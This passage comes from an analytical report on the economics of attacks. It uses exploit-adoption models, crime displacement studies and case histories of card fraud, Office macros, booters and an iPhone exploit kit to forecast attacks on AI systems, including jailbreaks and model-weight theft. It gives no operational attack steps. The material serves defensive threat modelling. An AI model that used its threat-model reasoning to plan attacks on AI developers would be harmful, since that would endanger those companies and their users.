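*C* is the cost of the new exploit and *r* is the revenue from each machine, so *C*/*r* is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to recover that cost. *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, and *θ*′ is the share of machines that the old and new exploits combined can reach. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is more expensive, and less time if each machine brings in more revenue or if the new exploit reaches many machines that the old one couldn't. If exploits cost nothing, the attacker has no reason to wait, and the model becomes the traditional one,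 in which attackers use every weakness they can find.

The formula is more useful for showing these directions than for predicting dates, since nobody outside a criminal group knows the group's costs or revenue. The researchers instead drew predictions from it that they could check, namely that mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and take more than 100 days to replace an exploit that works.

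They tested the predictions on records from the security company Symantec that covered more than a million computers for up to three years. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are about 2.3 million records of paired attacks, in which similar computers faced one attack and then another. Symantec's software recognised 1,573 types of attack, but the researchers dropped 112 because each could point to more than one flaw.

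In every category of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. A second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still relied on the same exploit. Attackers seldom used two different flaws in the same version of a program, although the results for server software were inconclusive. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The exploit code for the second was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the first, so it took almost no effort to make, and the model predicts that attackers will add another exploit under those conditions.

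These results fit the theory well, but they don't prove that attackers were avoiding work. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that few people may have been able to write exploits, or that attackers may have had trouble finding suppliers. They consider the first explanation unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets. Their statistical model explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, even after allowing for the victim's location and habits. The data stop in 2013. They cover attacks that antivirus software recognised, so they would largely miss an exploit built for a handful of victims.

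For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) got into a Russian criminal market and recorded 38 packages of exploits for sale or rent. A doubling in an exploit's price went with a halving of the odds that attackers were using it on a large scale. This correlation comes from only one market, but it is what we would expect from the break-even formula.

The market also spreads the fixed cost among many customers. Renting a kit of ready-made exploits for three weeks cost about $700 on average, while buying a standalone exploit package cost about $3,000. Renters got older exploits, half of which had been publicly known for more than nine months when they first appeared in the kits. A sophisticated attack could reach mass attackers in the same way, once someone else has paid for the preparation and wants to recover the cost.

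More recent figures suggest that attackers still don't exploit most flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, reports the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the flaws published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's summary of the report. Attackers seem to have waited more than a year after publication to exploit 148 of the 495. VulnCheck found a similar share among flaws that AI tools had helped to find, with 14 exploited out of 1,061. A larger supply of known flaws doesn't by itself give attackers a reason to use them.

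But 23% of the 495 flaws had been exploited no later than a day after publication, which doesn't fit a model of attackers who put off work. Criminals who expect large payments can afford to move faster. Another VulnCheck report (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were discovered because someone was already exploiting them. Exploits for unknown flaws are usually expensive, so some criminals, or their suppliers, clearly do pay for costly attacks. However, that figure is a share of flaws, not victims, and a state may have been the first to exploit some of them. The work-averse model was meant only for mass attackers, and ransom gangs that pick rich companies are closer to targeted attackers.

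Old attacks may also stop working sooner on AI services than they did on the software in Symantec's records. When a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can block a known jailbreak for every customer at once, whereas millions of owners had to patch Internet Explorer separately. *λ* in the formula is then very high, and an attacker has less reason to keep using an old method. A stolen password, however, works until its owner changes it.

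### Attackers who want something other than money

This analysis applies to attackers who want to make money, but some of the most worrying attackers on AI systems have other goals. A state that wants a rival's model, or a saboteur who wants to ruin it, won't stop just because the operation loses money. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers driven by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as well-resourced groups that pursue a single target. Carlini, Nasr and their co-authors do the same, though they note that curiosity drove early internet attacks such as the Morris worm, and that ideology drove the hackers who defaced the US Department of Justice's website in 1996.

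These attackers still have limited staff, time and money, and they choose among different ways of getting what they want. The gain in the formula can be anything the attacker values. Allodi and colleagues allow it to be admiration on a hacker forum, and for a state it could be the amount the government would pay to have the model a year sooner. Even the best-equipped intelligence agencies tend to use the least sophisticated tool that will do the job, which supports the assumption that states economise.

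Suppose an agency wants one company's model. A phishing campaign would cost $100,000 with a 20% chance of success, and an elaborate operation would cost $8 million with a 60% chance. The agency should try phishing first, because a 20% chance of saving $8 million is worth $1.6 million, far more than the campaign's $100,000 cost. If phishing fails, the elaborate operation is worthwhile if the agency values the model at more than about $13.3 million. The agency might skip the phishing if a failed attempt would alert the company.

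This agency switches to sophisticated attacks as soon as cheap ones fail against one company, whereas a mass attacker waits until cheap attacks are no longer profitable on average. A well-defended AI developer could therefore face sophisticated attacks while leaked passwords still work almost everywhere else. An agency that already owns the tool it needs has even less reason to wait.

An attacker's motive also changes other terms in the formula. Schechter and Smith point out that terrorists benefit from damage even if they steal nothing, and probably feel they have less to lose if caught, so penalties deter them less. A competitor benefits from the victim's losses and doesn't need to spread the cost over many targets. It may look for mistakes specific to one company's systems, which a thief wouldn't find worth the search. An insider usually commits one crime against one employer, and so compares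 the loot with the cost of taking it.

Thrill-seekers fit the formula least well. Someone who hacks for the challenge or for admiration may value an attack because it is difficult, and could choose a harder method even when an easy one is available. They can invent new techniques long before criminals could profit from doing so, but their small budgets make them unlikely to account for many attacks that need more than time and skill.

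The formula also becomes impossible to refute if any motive can count as a gain, because every attack that happens must then have been worth it to somebody, and the model predicts nothing. It is useful for predicting attacks by states and saboteurs only if an analyst can say beforehand what they want, roughly how much they value it and what they can spend. Those estimates are much less certain than the price of an exploit kit, so it is harder to predict when states will move to sophisticated attacks than when criminals will.

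## When an easy crime is blocked, do offenders turn to a harder one?

When an easy attack stops being profitable, a criminal group can give up or move to a harder one. Criminologists have studied this choice for decades, mostly among burglars, thieves and drug dealers. Most of those offenders don't seem to move to anything else. The main exceptions are people strongly committed to a goal or a criminal career, such as terrorists and professional car thieves, and even they tend to choose the next easiest method rather than a much harder one.

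### The forms of displacement

Criminologists call it displacement when blocking one opportunity moves a crime instead of preventing it. A burglar who finds new locks on a street can try another street (spatial displacement), come back at a different hour (temporal), pick a house without the locks (target), get in through a window (tactical), or take up shoplifting (offence). A move from simple to sophisticated attacks on AI systems would be tactical displacement, though tactical displacement is usually just a change of method, and the new method may be no harder than the old one.

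The opposite effect is a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among people and places that the measure didn't directly protect. When houses on one street get new locks, burglars may avoid the next street too, because they overestimate how many houses have the locks or decide that the remaining houses aren't worth the effort.

According to one older view, criminals have a fixed drive to offend, so blocking one outlet sends them to another. The rational-choice account treats each crime as a separate decision. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, write it as an inequality, in which a crime becomes more likely when:

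*p* × benefits > (1 − *p*) × costs

Here *p* is the offender's own estimate of the chance of success, and the costs are those of failing, such as prison. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the chance of successfully hijacking a flight from a US airport fell from 30% to 5% after new security measures in early 1973. At 30%, a hijacking is worthwhile if the benefits are more than 2.3 times the costs, but at 5% they have to be more than 19 times the costs.

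A hijacker who gives up at that point will commit another crime only if it passes the same test, and perhaps none will. Someone who occasionally steals from a local supermarket is unlikely to cross town to do it. When the criminologists Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, only 43% said they would look for another target after something stopped them. Some took being stopped as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

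### What evaluations of crime prevention found

The most cited review is *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009). It collected more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for example with better locks or identity checks. Of these, 102 looked for displacement or diffusion. Many looked for several kinds, so the review covers about 570 separate examinations. The table shows the results as reported in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

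| What might change | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method (tactical) | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Overall, displacement was no more common than its opposite, diffusion, but only because of the studies of place. In the other four rows together, evaluators found displacement in 84 of 300 examinations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). The review's best-known result is therefore mostly about whether crime moves to a nearby place, which hardly matters to someone attacking a server from another country.

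The 22% for tactical displacement comes from just 49 examinations and is weaker evidence than it looks. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each study contained evidence "consistent with" displacement. According to the Center's notes on the data, *Appendix A*, many of the studies were too poorly designed to be sure either way, and the percentages should be used only as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers could measure the size of displacement in just 13 studies, and only for movement between places. In those studies, the displaced crime was on average less than the crime prevented.

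Later reviews improved on this by estimating how much crime moved instead of counting the studies that found any movement. In 2011 Bowers, Johnson and colleagues pooled data from 16 evaluations of policing focused on particular areas, and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. In 2012 Braga and colleagues reviewed policing at crime hot spots and found a small but statistically significant diffusion of benefits across 13 studies. But these reviews, too, looked at movement between places, so they add very little about whether offenders change methods.

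One of the few careful studies of whether offenders change methods tracked burglaries after gates closed off the alleys behind a group of houses. Burglars eventually began to get in more often through the front or by other routes, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. Some offenders changed tactics and others apparently stopped.

### Who changes method, and why unfamiliar methods come last

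The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three predictors of displacement: the offender's motivation, their familiarity with the alternatives, and whether there are suitable opportunities nearby.

Career criminals are more likely than opportunists to look for new targets or learn new skills. People who steal for money look for something that pays about as well, and people with a drug addiction look for something that will pay for drugs. When police and street closures broke up a street prostitution market in London, researchers found that many of the women had worked there only because it was an easy way to make money. Many quit once it became riskier and took more effort.

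Offenders prefer places, targets and methods like those they already know, and the further an alternative is from what they know, the less likely they are to switch to it. They usually learn skills from other offenders and from their own crimes. Someone who takes up an unfamiliar method has to spend time learning it before it earns anything, and can't judge its risks or rewards well in the meantime. Learning a new method is therefore a fixed cost like those in the break-even formula, but it involves time and uncertainty as well as money. As a result, even highly motivated offenders tend to commit fewer crimes for a while after losing their usual method.

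An offender can keep using the old method if an unprotected target is nearby. When Swedish banks and shops introduced new identity checks for cheques, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no rise in a range of other crimes the fraudsters might have tried. Presumably few of those crimes were as easy or paid as well.

### Hijackers, terrorists and metal detectors

Terrorists are a harder test because they are more committed than most thieves. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They modeled several kinds of attack together so they could detect whether one rose as another fell. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and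 other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnapping.

Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, gives the quarterly figures from that study: 14 fewer hijackings, almost 12 more hostage incidents that didn't involve planes, and 7 more assassinations. Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military staff who had left the protected compounds increased.

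Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* reports that Enders has described the effect of metal detectors as one-for-one substitution. In later estimates reported by Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, the detectors cut hijackings by just over 12 a quarter, while other hostage-taking rose by about 4 at first and just over 5 in the long run. But they also cite an updated estimate that incidents with casualties rose by about 9 a quarter at first and 12 later. Hijackings before 2001 usually killed few people, so even a partial switch to other attacks could do more harm than the detectors prevented.

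It is also doubtful that the people who stopped hijacking planes were the ones who started kidnapping. Sandler puts hijackings worldwide before 1973 at more than 16 a quarter, which would be over 320 in the five years from 1968. Dugan and colleagues called a hijacking terrorist only if the hijacker made a political, economic, religious or social demand, and their analysis of 1947 to 1985 included only 123 such cases. So most of the hijackers the detectors stopped were probably not terrorists in this sense. Many wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, and kidnapping a diplomat would not have helped those who wanted the flight.

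Dugan and colleagues tested terrorist and non-terrorist hijackings separately. Their figures imply that after the measures of early 1973, the rate of non-terrorist attempts fell by about 63% and the rate of terrorist attempts by about 47%. Only the first fall was statistically significant. They concluded that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists, but acknowledged that the difference between the groups was weak evidence for this. There were so few terrorist cases that a real fall could easily have failed to reach significance. The measures also included police at airport checkpoints and an agreement between the United States and Cuba, so the effect can't be attributed to metal detectors alone.

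Even so, we have good reasons to expect committed groups to switch to another crime where casual offenders would stop. A terrorist group wants publicity or political concessions, and it can pursue these by kidnapping as well as by hijacking. It still has its members, money and weapons after airports install detectors. It may also gain from an attack that fails, through news coverage or a martyr. The right-hand side of the inequality is then small or even negative, so a lower chance of success deters the group much less.

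But the terrorists in these studies moved mostly to methods that other terrorists already used. Kidnapping takes a lot of planning, as hijacking does, and it became easier by comparison when metal detectors made hijacking harder. Terrorists also got around the detectors by replacing metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of flammable liquid. These were fairly simple changes, and Sandler points out that news reports let other groups copy them quickly. The record is good evidence that determined adversaries will switch methods, but weaker evidence that they will put in the effort to develop a far more difficult one.

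### Car thieves and the long wait for a harder method

Car theft shows how long a change of method can take. An electronic immobiliser stops an engine from starting without the right key, so a thief can no longer hot-wire the car. Manufacturers began fitting immobilisers to ordinary British cars in 1991 or 1992, and the European Union made them compulsory in new cars from 1998. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study for the British Home Office, estimates that half of all vehicles in England and Wales had one by 2000. Over the next five years, recorded vehicle thefts there fell by 41%. Thefts in Scotland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia, the United States and Canada fell by 34% to 46% in the five years after half of each country's vehicles had immobilisers.

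Other things were also reducing crime. Vehicle theft in England and Wales had been falling since 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilisers. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit immobilisers with a quarter to a half of the fall in stolen vehicles. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compared car models in the Netherlands and estimated that the device halved the risk of theft between 1995 and 2008, even after allowing for thieves who moved to unprotected cars.

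At first, thieves moved to older cars without immobilisers, where the method they knew still worked. They had little reason to learn another while these cars were common. In Australia, thefts continued to rise until 2001, about twelve years after the first immobilisers appeared there. As old cars disappeared, some of the remaining thieves broke into houses to take the keys, or robbed the drivers. This was more harmful than hot-wiring, but it needed no knowledge of electronics. Taking the keys resembles stealing an employee's password instead of attacking an AI model.

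By 2016 criminals could buy equipment that defeated immobilisers, but judging by theft rates, few seemed to be using it. Morgan and colleagues offered four possible explanations. Fewer people might want to steal cars. The price of the equipment, and the need to buy it in advance, might put off opportunists. Cameras and number-plate recognition might make theft unattractive anyway. Finally, knowledge of the equipment might not have spread yet. This worried the researchers most, because thefts could then rise as experienced thieves taught casual ones.

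Electronic theft did spread. Many newer cars unlock and start when the key is nearby, and a thief with a repeater can relay the signal from a key inside a house to the car outside. Police Professional's *Electronic devices used in vehicle thefts to be banned* cites the 2022/23 Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which offenders had manipulated the signal from a remote locking device in 40% of vehicle thefts. London's police put the share there at about 60%. By 2026 British police chiefs believed that thieves had used such electronic devices in most recent vehicle thefts, according to NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it illegal to possess them.

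About thirty years passed between the first immobilisers and the 40% figure. That gap overstates how long thieves took to adapt, because keyless entry created a weakness that earlier cars with immobilisers didn't have. By then, thieves could also buy a finished device and use it without understanding the electronics, so the technique was already easy for them.

### Does the same pattern hold for attacks on AI systems?

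People who attack AI systems vary at least as much as the offenders in these studies. The Discord group that got into Claude Mythos Preview seems to have mainly wanted to try the model, so it might well have given up if Anthropic had closed its route in. A state that wants a particular company's model is more like a terrorist group, because it has several ways to get the model and staff who can try another when one is blocked. Criminal gangs probably fall between the two, like professional car thieves. The low displacement rates in Guerette and Bowers are therefore a reasonable guide to opportunists but a poor one to states.

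Those rates may also be too low. Offenders can move to places where researchers have no data, or to offences that are hard to detect or that victims seldom report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives internet fraud as an example. Such moves are even harder to detect with AI systems. Someone evaluating locks can check burglary figures in nearby streets, but an attacker blocked by one AI company can try another anywhere in the world, and no outsider sees both companies' records. Most evaluations also follow offenders for only a short time, so they would have missed a change as slow as the one in car theft.

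Some of the protection from diffusion probably weakens online too. A burglar can't easily tell which houses on the next street have new locks, but a program can test thousands of servers for almost nothing.

Computer crime differs most from physical crime in how attackers learn. A burglar who wants to pick locks has to practise, while a computer attacker can download someone else's program and use it the same day. Hijackings give some idea of how fast a method can spread when it is easy to copy. Dugan and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Holden, who estimated that each successful US hijacking for ransom between 1968 and 1972 led to about two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed hijackings had no such effect. In computer crime, a tool that has worked can spread without news coverage, and some criminals already rent exploits by the week.

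Software doesn't remove every obstacle. A copied jailbreak may work for anyone with an account, but someone with a copied program for poisoning training data still has to get the poisoned data into what a developer collects, and a bank thief still needs money mules. Familiarity should therefore matter least for attacks that need only a prompt or an internet connection, and much more for those that depend on access, helpers or months of planning.

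Defenders can also change AI services faster than drivers replace cars. Immobilisers took about eight years to reach half of Britain's vehicles, and thieves could use their old methods on the rest. Blocking a jailbreak for every customer at once is more like West Germany in the 1960s, when steering locks quickly reached a large share of cars and thefts fell sharply. It is also fairly similar to banks replacing their customers' cards with chip-and-PIN ones. The decades-long delay seen in car theft is therefore probably much too long an estimate for attacks that spread as software.

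## How long did hackers and card fraudsters take to change methods?

When a defence blocked an easy method, fraudsters and hackers usually switched to another easy one within hours or months. Harder methods took years to reach ordinary criminals, and some never became common. The cases with the clearest dates involve payment cards, logins, Office documents, denial-of-service attacks and iPhones.

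### British payment cards

British shoppers used to sign for card purchases, and a criminal could copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. Chip-and-PIN cards added a chip that is much harder to copy and replaced the signature with a four-digit PIN. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the scheme began on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in shops equipped for it on 14 February 2006.

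Fraudsters quickly turned to buying things online, by phone or by post, where nobody checks the chip. Pinsent Masons (2005) reported losses of £90.6 million from these purchases in the first half of 2005, up 29% from a year earlier. The table combines figures from Electronic Payments International, PYMNTS (2011) and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The totals also include identity theft.

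| Year | Purchases without the card (£m) | Counterfeit cards (£m) | Lost, stolen or intercepted cards (£m) | All card fraud (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 150.8 | 129.7 | 187.3 | 504.8 |
| 2006 | 212.7 | 98.6 | 83.9 | 427.0 |
| 2008 | 328.4 | 169.8 | 64.3 | 609.9 |
| 2010 | 226.9 | 47.6 | 52.8 | 365.4 |
| 2025 | 423.5 | 4.7 | 112.6 | 594.9 |

Between 2004 and 2006, fraud losses from purchases made without the physical card rose by £62 million, while all other fraud losses fell by £140 million. Even if the whole increase came from fraudsters changing methods, it offset less than half of the fall. Some of the increase probably came from online shopping, which grew more than sixfold between 2001 and 2008, faster than these losses did.

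Counterfeiting took longer to recover. Losses from it fell by a quarter in 2005 and barely changed in 2006, but by 2007 they were higher than before chip and PIN. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2020) explain that criminals could steal PINs more easily once customers typed them in everywhere. The cards still had magnetic stripes, so criminals could copy them and use the copies in countries without chip terminals. Fraud abroad on British cards nearly doubled, from £117.1 million in 2006 to £230.1 million in 2008.

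Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, say that banks correctly expected lower losses from lost and stolen cards but didn't foresee how quickly fraudsters would move to foreign cash machines and purchases that didn't require the physical card. In their model, the attacker always uses the cheapest weakness left, and the defender identifies it by watching the attack.

Some of the new counterfeiting was harder than the old kind because criminals had to tamper with shop terminals to record PINs, but they then copied the stolen details onto an ordinary magnetic stripe. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, dates the lasting fall in counterfeiting to 2009. The industry attributed the fall to the spread of chip terminals abroad. By 2025 counterfeit cards accounted for less than 1% of losses.

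A few criminals attacked the chip system itself. A thief can make a terminal accept any PIN by placing a small device between the terminal and a stolen card. Criminals in France had used a version of this attack by 2014, but it doesn't seem to have become common in Britain. UK Finance reports that criminals typically get the cards used in lost-and-stolen fraud through low-tech methods, such as distracting the owner.

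These figures count losses to banks and shops, but not losses that banks refuse to refund. The Light Blue Touchpaper post points out that when banks introduced passwords for online card purchases, they also changed their terms to make customers liable for fraud that got past the password. Some of the fall in losses after 2008 may therefore have come from shifting losses to customers.

### One-time codes and stolen login sessions

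Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a one-time code sent to the user's phone. Banks use similar checks for online card payments. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* attributes a fall in card fraud to the rollout of stronger checks over the previous two years. Losses from purchases made without the physical card fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023, but returned to £412.5 million in 2024 and rose again in 2025.

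UK Finance says criminals commonly get past the checks by tricking customers into revealing their codes. They use a code to make a single purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. This takes little technical skill, but the criminal has to deceive each victim. In the break-even formula, the checks raised the cost per target and left the fixed cost low.

Fraudsters also earn less per case than they used to. The average loss from a fraudulent purchase made without the physical card fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. UK Finance credits the checks with lowering average losses, but the average had already fallen to about £170 by 2021, so their recent rollout can explain only part of the change.

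Stealing the session is a technically harder way around multi-factor login. After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a token so the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. A thief who copies the token can use the account without the password or the code. Thieves can take it with malware, or with a fake login page that passes what the victim types to the real site and intercepts the token that comes back.

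In 2013 Florêncio and Herley argued that thieves had little reason to intercept live sessions while equally valuable accounts were protected only by passwords. By 2022 the technique was much easier to get. *The Human Factor 2023* (2023), by Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes the "commoditization" of ways to bypass multi-factor login. This suggests that criminals could use session theft without developing it themselves, but it doesn't show how many did.

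Any delay here is hard to measure because organisations adopted multi-factor login at different times, and attackers can keep using stolen passwords on the many accounts that still lack it. They also still try stolen keys on AI services, as Symantec's decoy server recorded in 2026.

### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. For years criminals emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded people to switch them on. In October 2021 Microsoft announced that it would block an older kind of Excel macro by default, and in February 2022 it announced the same for the more widely used VBA macros. It began introducing the changes in 2022 and paused briefly that July.

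Attackers changed methods before Microsoft had finished blocking macros by default. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* found that use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files (which hold other files, like a ZIP archive) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Large groups can noticeably affect these counts. For example, a spike in the older Excel macros in March 2022 probably came from one group running more and bigger campaigns.

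The new methods were no harder for criminals to use. Microsoft's macro block relied on a label that marks files from the internet. If an attacker put a document inside a disk image, the image got the label but the document didn't, so the victim could still switch on the document's macros. Attackers could also send a shortcut file instead of a macro, which ran malware when the victim clicked it.

In 2020, the security company Outflank demonstrated how to avoid the label, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Criminals adopted the trick widely when they needed it, about two years after the demonstration but only months after Microsoft's announcements. The work-averse attackers in Allodi and colleagues' model would also wait until they needed a new method.

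Attackers kept changing methods after that. Bonderud (2023) reports that attacks using files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, began in December 2022, with more than 60 confirmed by February 2023. IBM saw very few of these attacks after March, probably because Microsoft started blocking dangerous files inside OneNote documents in April. Attackers were also using disk images less by then. In 2023 the most common type, ISO files, made up only 3% of the container files that IBM saw delivering malware.

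Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes how one group would try a new technique and others would copy it within weeks or months. The company's researchers correctly predicted that attackers would move away from macros, but wrongly expected Excel add-in files to replace them. Attackers used those files only slightly more than before.

Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns using VBA macros in 2021 and nearly as many using the older kind of macro, but by 2023 macros barely appeared in its data, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

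### Services that sell denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars, and buyers need almost no skill. Police have repeatedly seized booters' web addresses. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that attack traffic fell only temporarily after the FBI targeted 15 of them in December 2018. One booter quickly returned at a new address.

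*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation. On 14 December 2022 police took down 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, after a median of 19 hours. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the takedown may have caused only part of the drop.

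In May 2023 police took down 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours, and the takedown had no clear effect on the number of attacks. The median time owners took to get a site working after registering a new address fell from eight hours after the December takedown to two hours after the one in May.

Twenty-three of the 48 booters targeted in the takedowns never returned, and those that returned got 80–90% fewer visits on their new sites than on their old ones. But the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both operations, and new small booters appeared. Customers could keep buying simple attacks, so they had no need to learn a harder method.

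Warnings to customers had a longer effect than either takedown. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency placed adverts telling people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. This suggests that many customers were casual offenders, like those in the crime-prevention studies who gave up when a crime became riskier.

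### An iPhone exploit kit

Criminals sometimes get a sophisticated method from governments or their suppliers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows an iPhone exploit kit through three groups of users in 2025. Coruna combined 23 exploits into five complete ways of taking over iPhones running software released between 2019 and 2023. To be attacked, an iPhone owner only had to open a malicious web page.

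In February 2025 Google captured parts of the kit from a customer of a surveillance company. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it on hacked Ukrainian websites, targeting selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had added software that stole cryptocurrency and put the kit on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere in the world.

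Google doesn't know how the kit reached the criminals, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. Google found that the criminals had once put a debugging version online with the exploits' internal names still readable. The kit's original developers would be unlikely to make that mistake, which suggests that the criminals were using a tool they hadn't built. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company iVerify called the attacks the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

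The kit took about ten months to get from the first customer Google saw to the criminals. It may be considerably older, since some of its exploits work only on software from 2019 and 2020. Apple fixed the flaw behind the kit's newest browser exploit in January 2024, almost two years before the criminals' campaign. The exploit no longer worked on updated phones, so it had lost much of its value to spies by the time the criminals used it. It was still useful to a mass attacker because enough people don't update their phones.

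### Which methods came first, and which lasted?

The table shows how long each change took. A sideways move is a switch to another method that was easy to develop, and an upward move is a switch to one that was harder to develop. The shares in different rows measure different things, so they aren't comparable.

| Defence | Attackers' answer | First use | Common use | Share or scale | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
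| Chip and PIN, January 2005 | Purchases without the card | Already in use; losses up within 6 months | Already common | 30% of card losses in 2004, 54% in 2008 | Sideways |
| Chip and PIN, January 2005 | Counterfeit cards used abroad | Unclear | 2–3 years | All counterfeiting was 28% of card losses in 2008 | Mostly sideways |
| Chip and PIN, January 2005 | Device that defeats the PIN check | By 2014 | Apparently never | Unknown | Up |
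| Stronger online payment checks, about 2021–23 | Tricking customers out of codes | Unclear | By 2024–25 | All purchases without the card were 71% of card losses in 2025 | Sideways |
| Multi-factor login, no single date | Stolen login sessions | Unclear | Widely available by 2022 | Unknown | Up |
| Macro blocking, announced October 2021 and February 2022 | Container and shortcut files | Before the block was complete | By June 2022 | Campaigns up nearly 175% | Sideways |
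| Macro blocking, announced October 2021 and February 2022 | OneNote files | December 2022 | Early 2023 | More than 60 confirmed attacks by February 2023 | Sideways |
| Booter takedown, December 2022 | Same service at a new address | Median of 19 hours | Attacks recovered in about 6 weeks | 25 of 48 returned | Same method |
| Booter takedown, May 2023 | Same service at a new address | Median of 42 hours | No clear fall in attacks | 11 of 11 returned | Same method |
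| iPhone update, January 2024 | Second-hand exploit kit on unpatched phones | Criminal use by late 2025 | Late 2025 | Unknown | Up |

The evidence that attackers move sideways first is fairly strong, because the pattern holds for cards, macros and booters, which involve different kinds of criminals and span almost twenty years. How quickly they move seems to depend on how much of the new method already exists. A booter's owner needed only a new address, while card counterfeiters needed stolen PINs and people to use the copies abroad.

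There is less evidence that harder methods spread when someone packages them. The iPhone kit is a clear example, and session theft seems to be another, but two cases are too few to establish a typical delay. Methods that spread are also easier to study than ones that criminals tried and dropped, so the delays for harder methods are probably biased towards methods that succeeded. Forecasts of attacks on AI systems that use these delays should allow for that bias.

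Attackers don't always keep using easy methods alongside harder ones. Malicious macros and counterfeit cards nearly disappeared, because Microsoft changed the default setting for almost everyone and chip terminals eventually spread abroad. Password attacks have lasted because each organisation decides how to protect its own accounts. Similarly, an AI provider can block a known jailbreak centrally but can't easily stop its customers from leaking their API keys.

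The iPhone kit suggests that attackers may take up a harder method while easier ones still work. There is no sign that the criminals adopted it because an easier method had failed, and they put it on scam sites, which can also steal from visitors in simpler ways. Presumably the kit had become cheap enough to be worth adding, like the costly attack in the break-even example once automation cuts its fixed cost far enough. Defenders who watch only for cheap attacks to stop working could miss a change that starts when a harder attack gets cheaper.

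## When would stealing model weights be worthwhile?

Stealing a model's weights is worthwhile when a full copy is worth enough more than what the thief could get by easier means to justify the break-in. The US government and the American companies whose models were queried say that Chinese AI companies have used one easier means, distillation. Distillation became harder in late 2026, which weakens one reason not to steal weights, but a company that can no longer distil still has other options. For a few states, theft has probably been worthwhile for some time.

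### Five ways to get a rival's capability

A rival can build a comparable model, wait for someone to publish one, distil it, recruit an insider or steal the weights.

Building a leading AI model is very expensive. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027. Companies also use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined.

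A company that only wants to use a good model can wait for one at almost no cost instead of stealing weights. Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, and several Chinese developers publish their weights. Waiting doesn't help the leading Chinese developers, because they make the models everyone else is waiting for.

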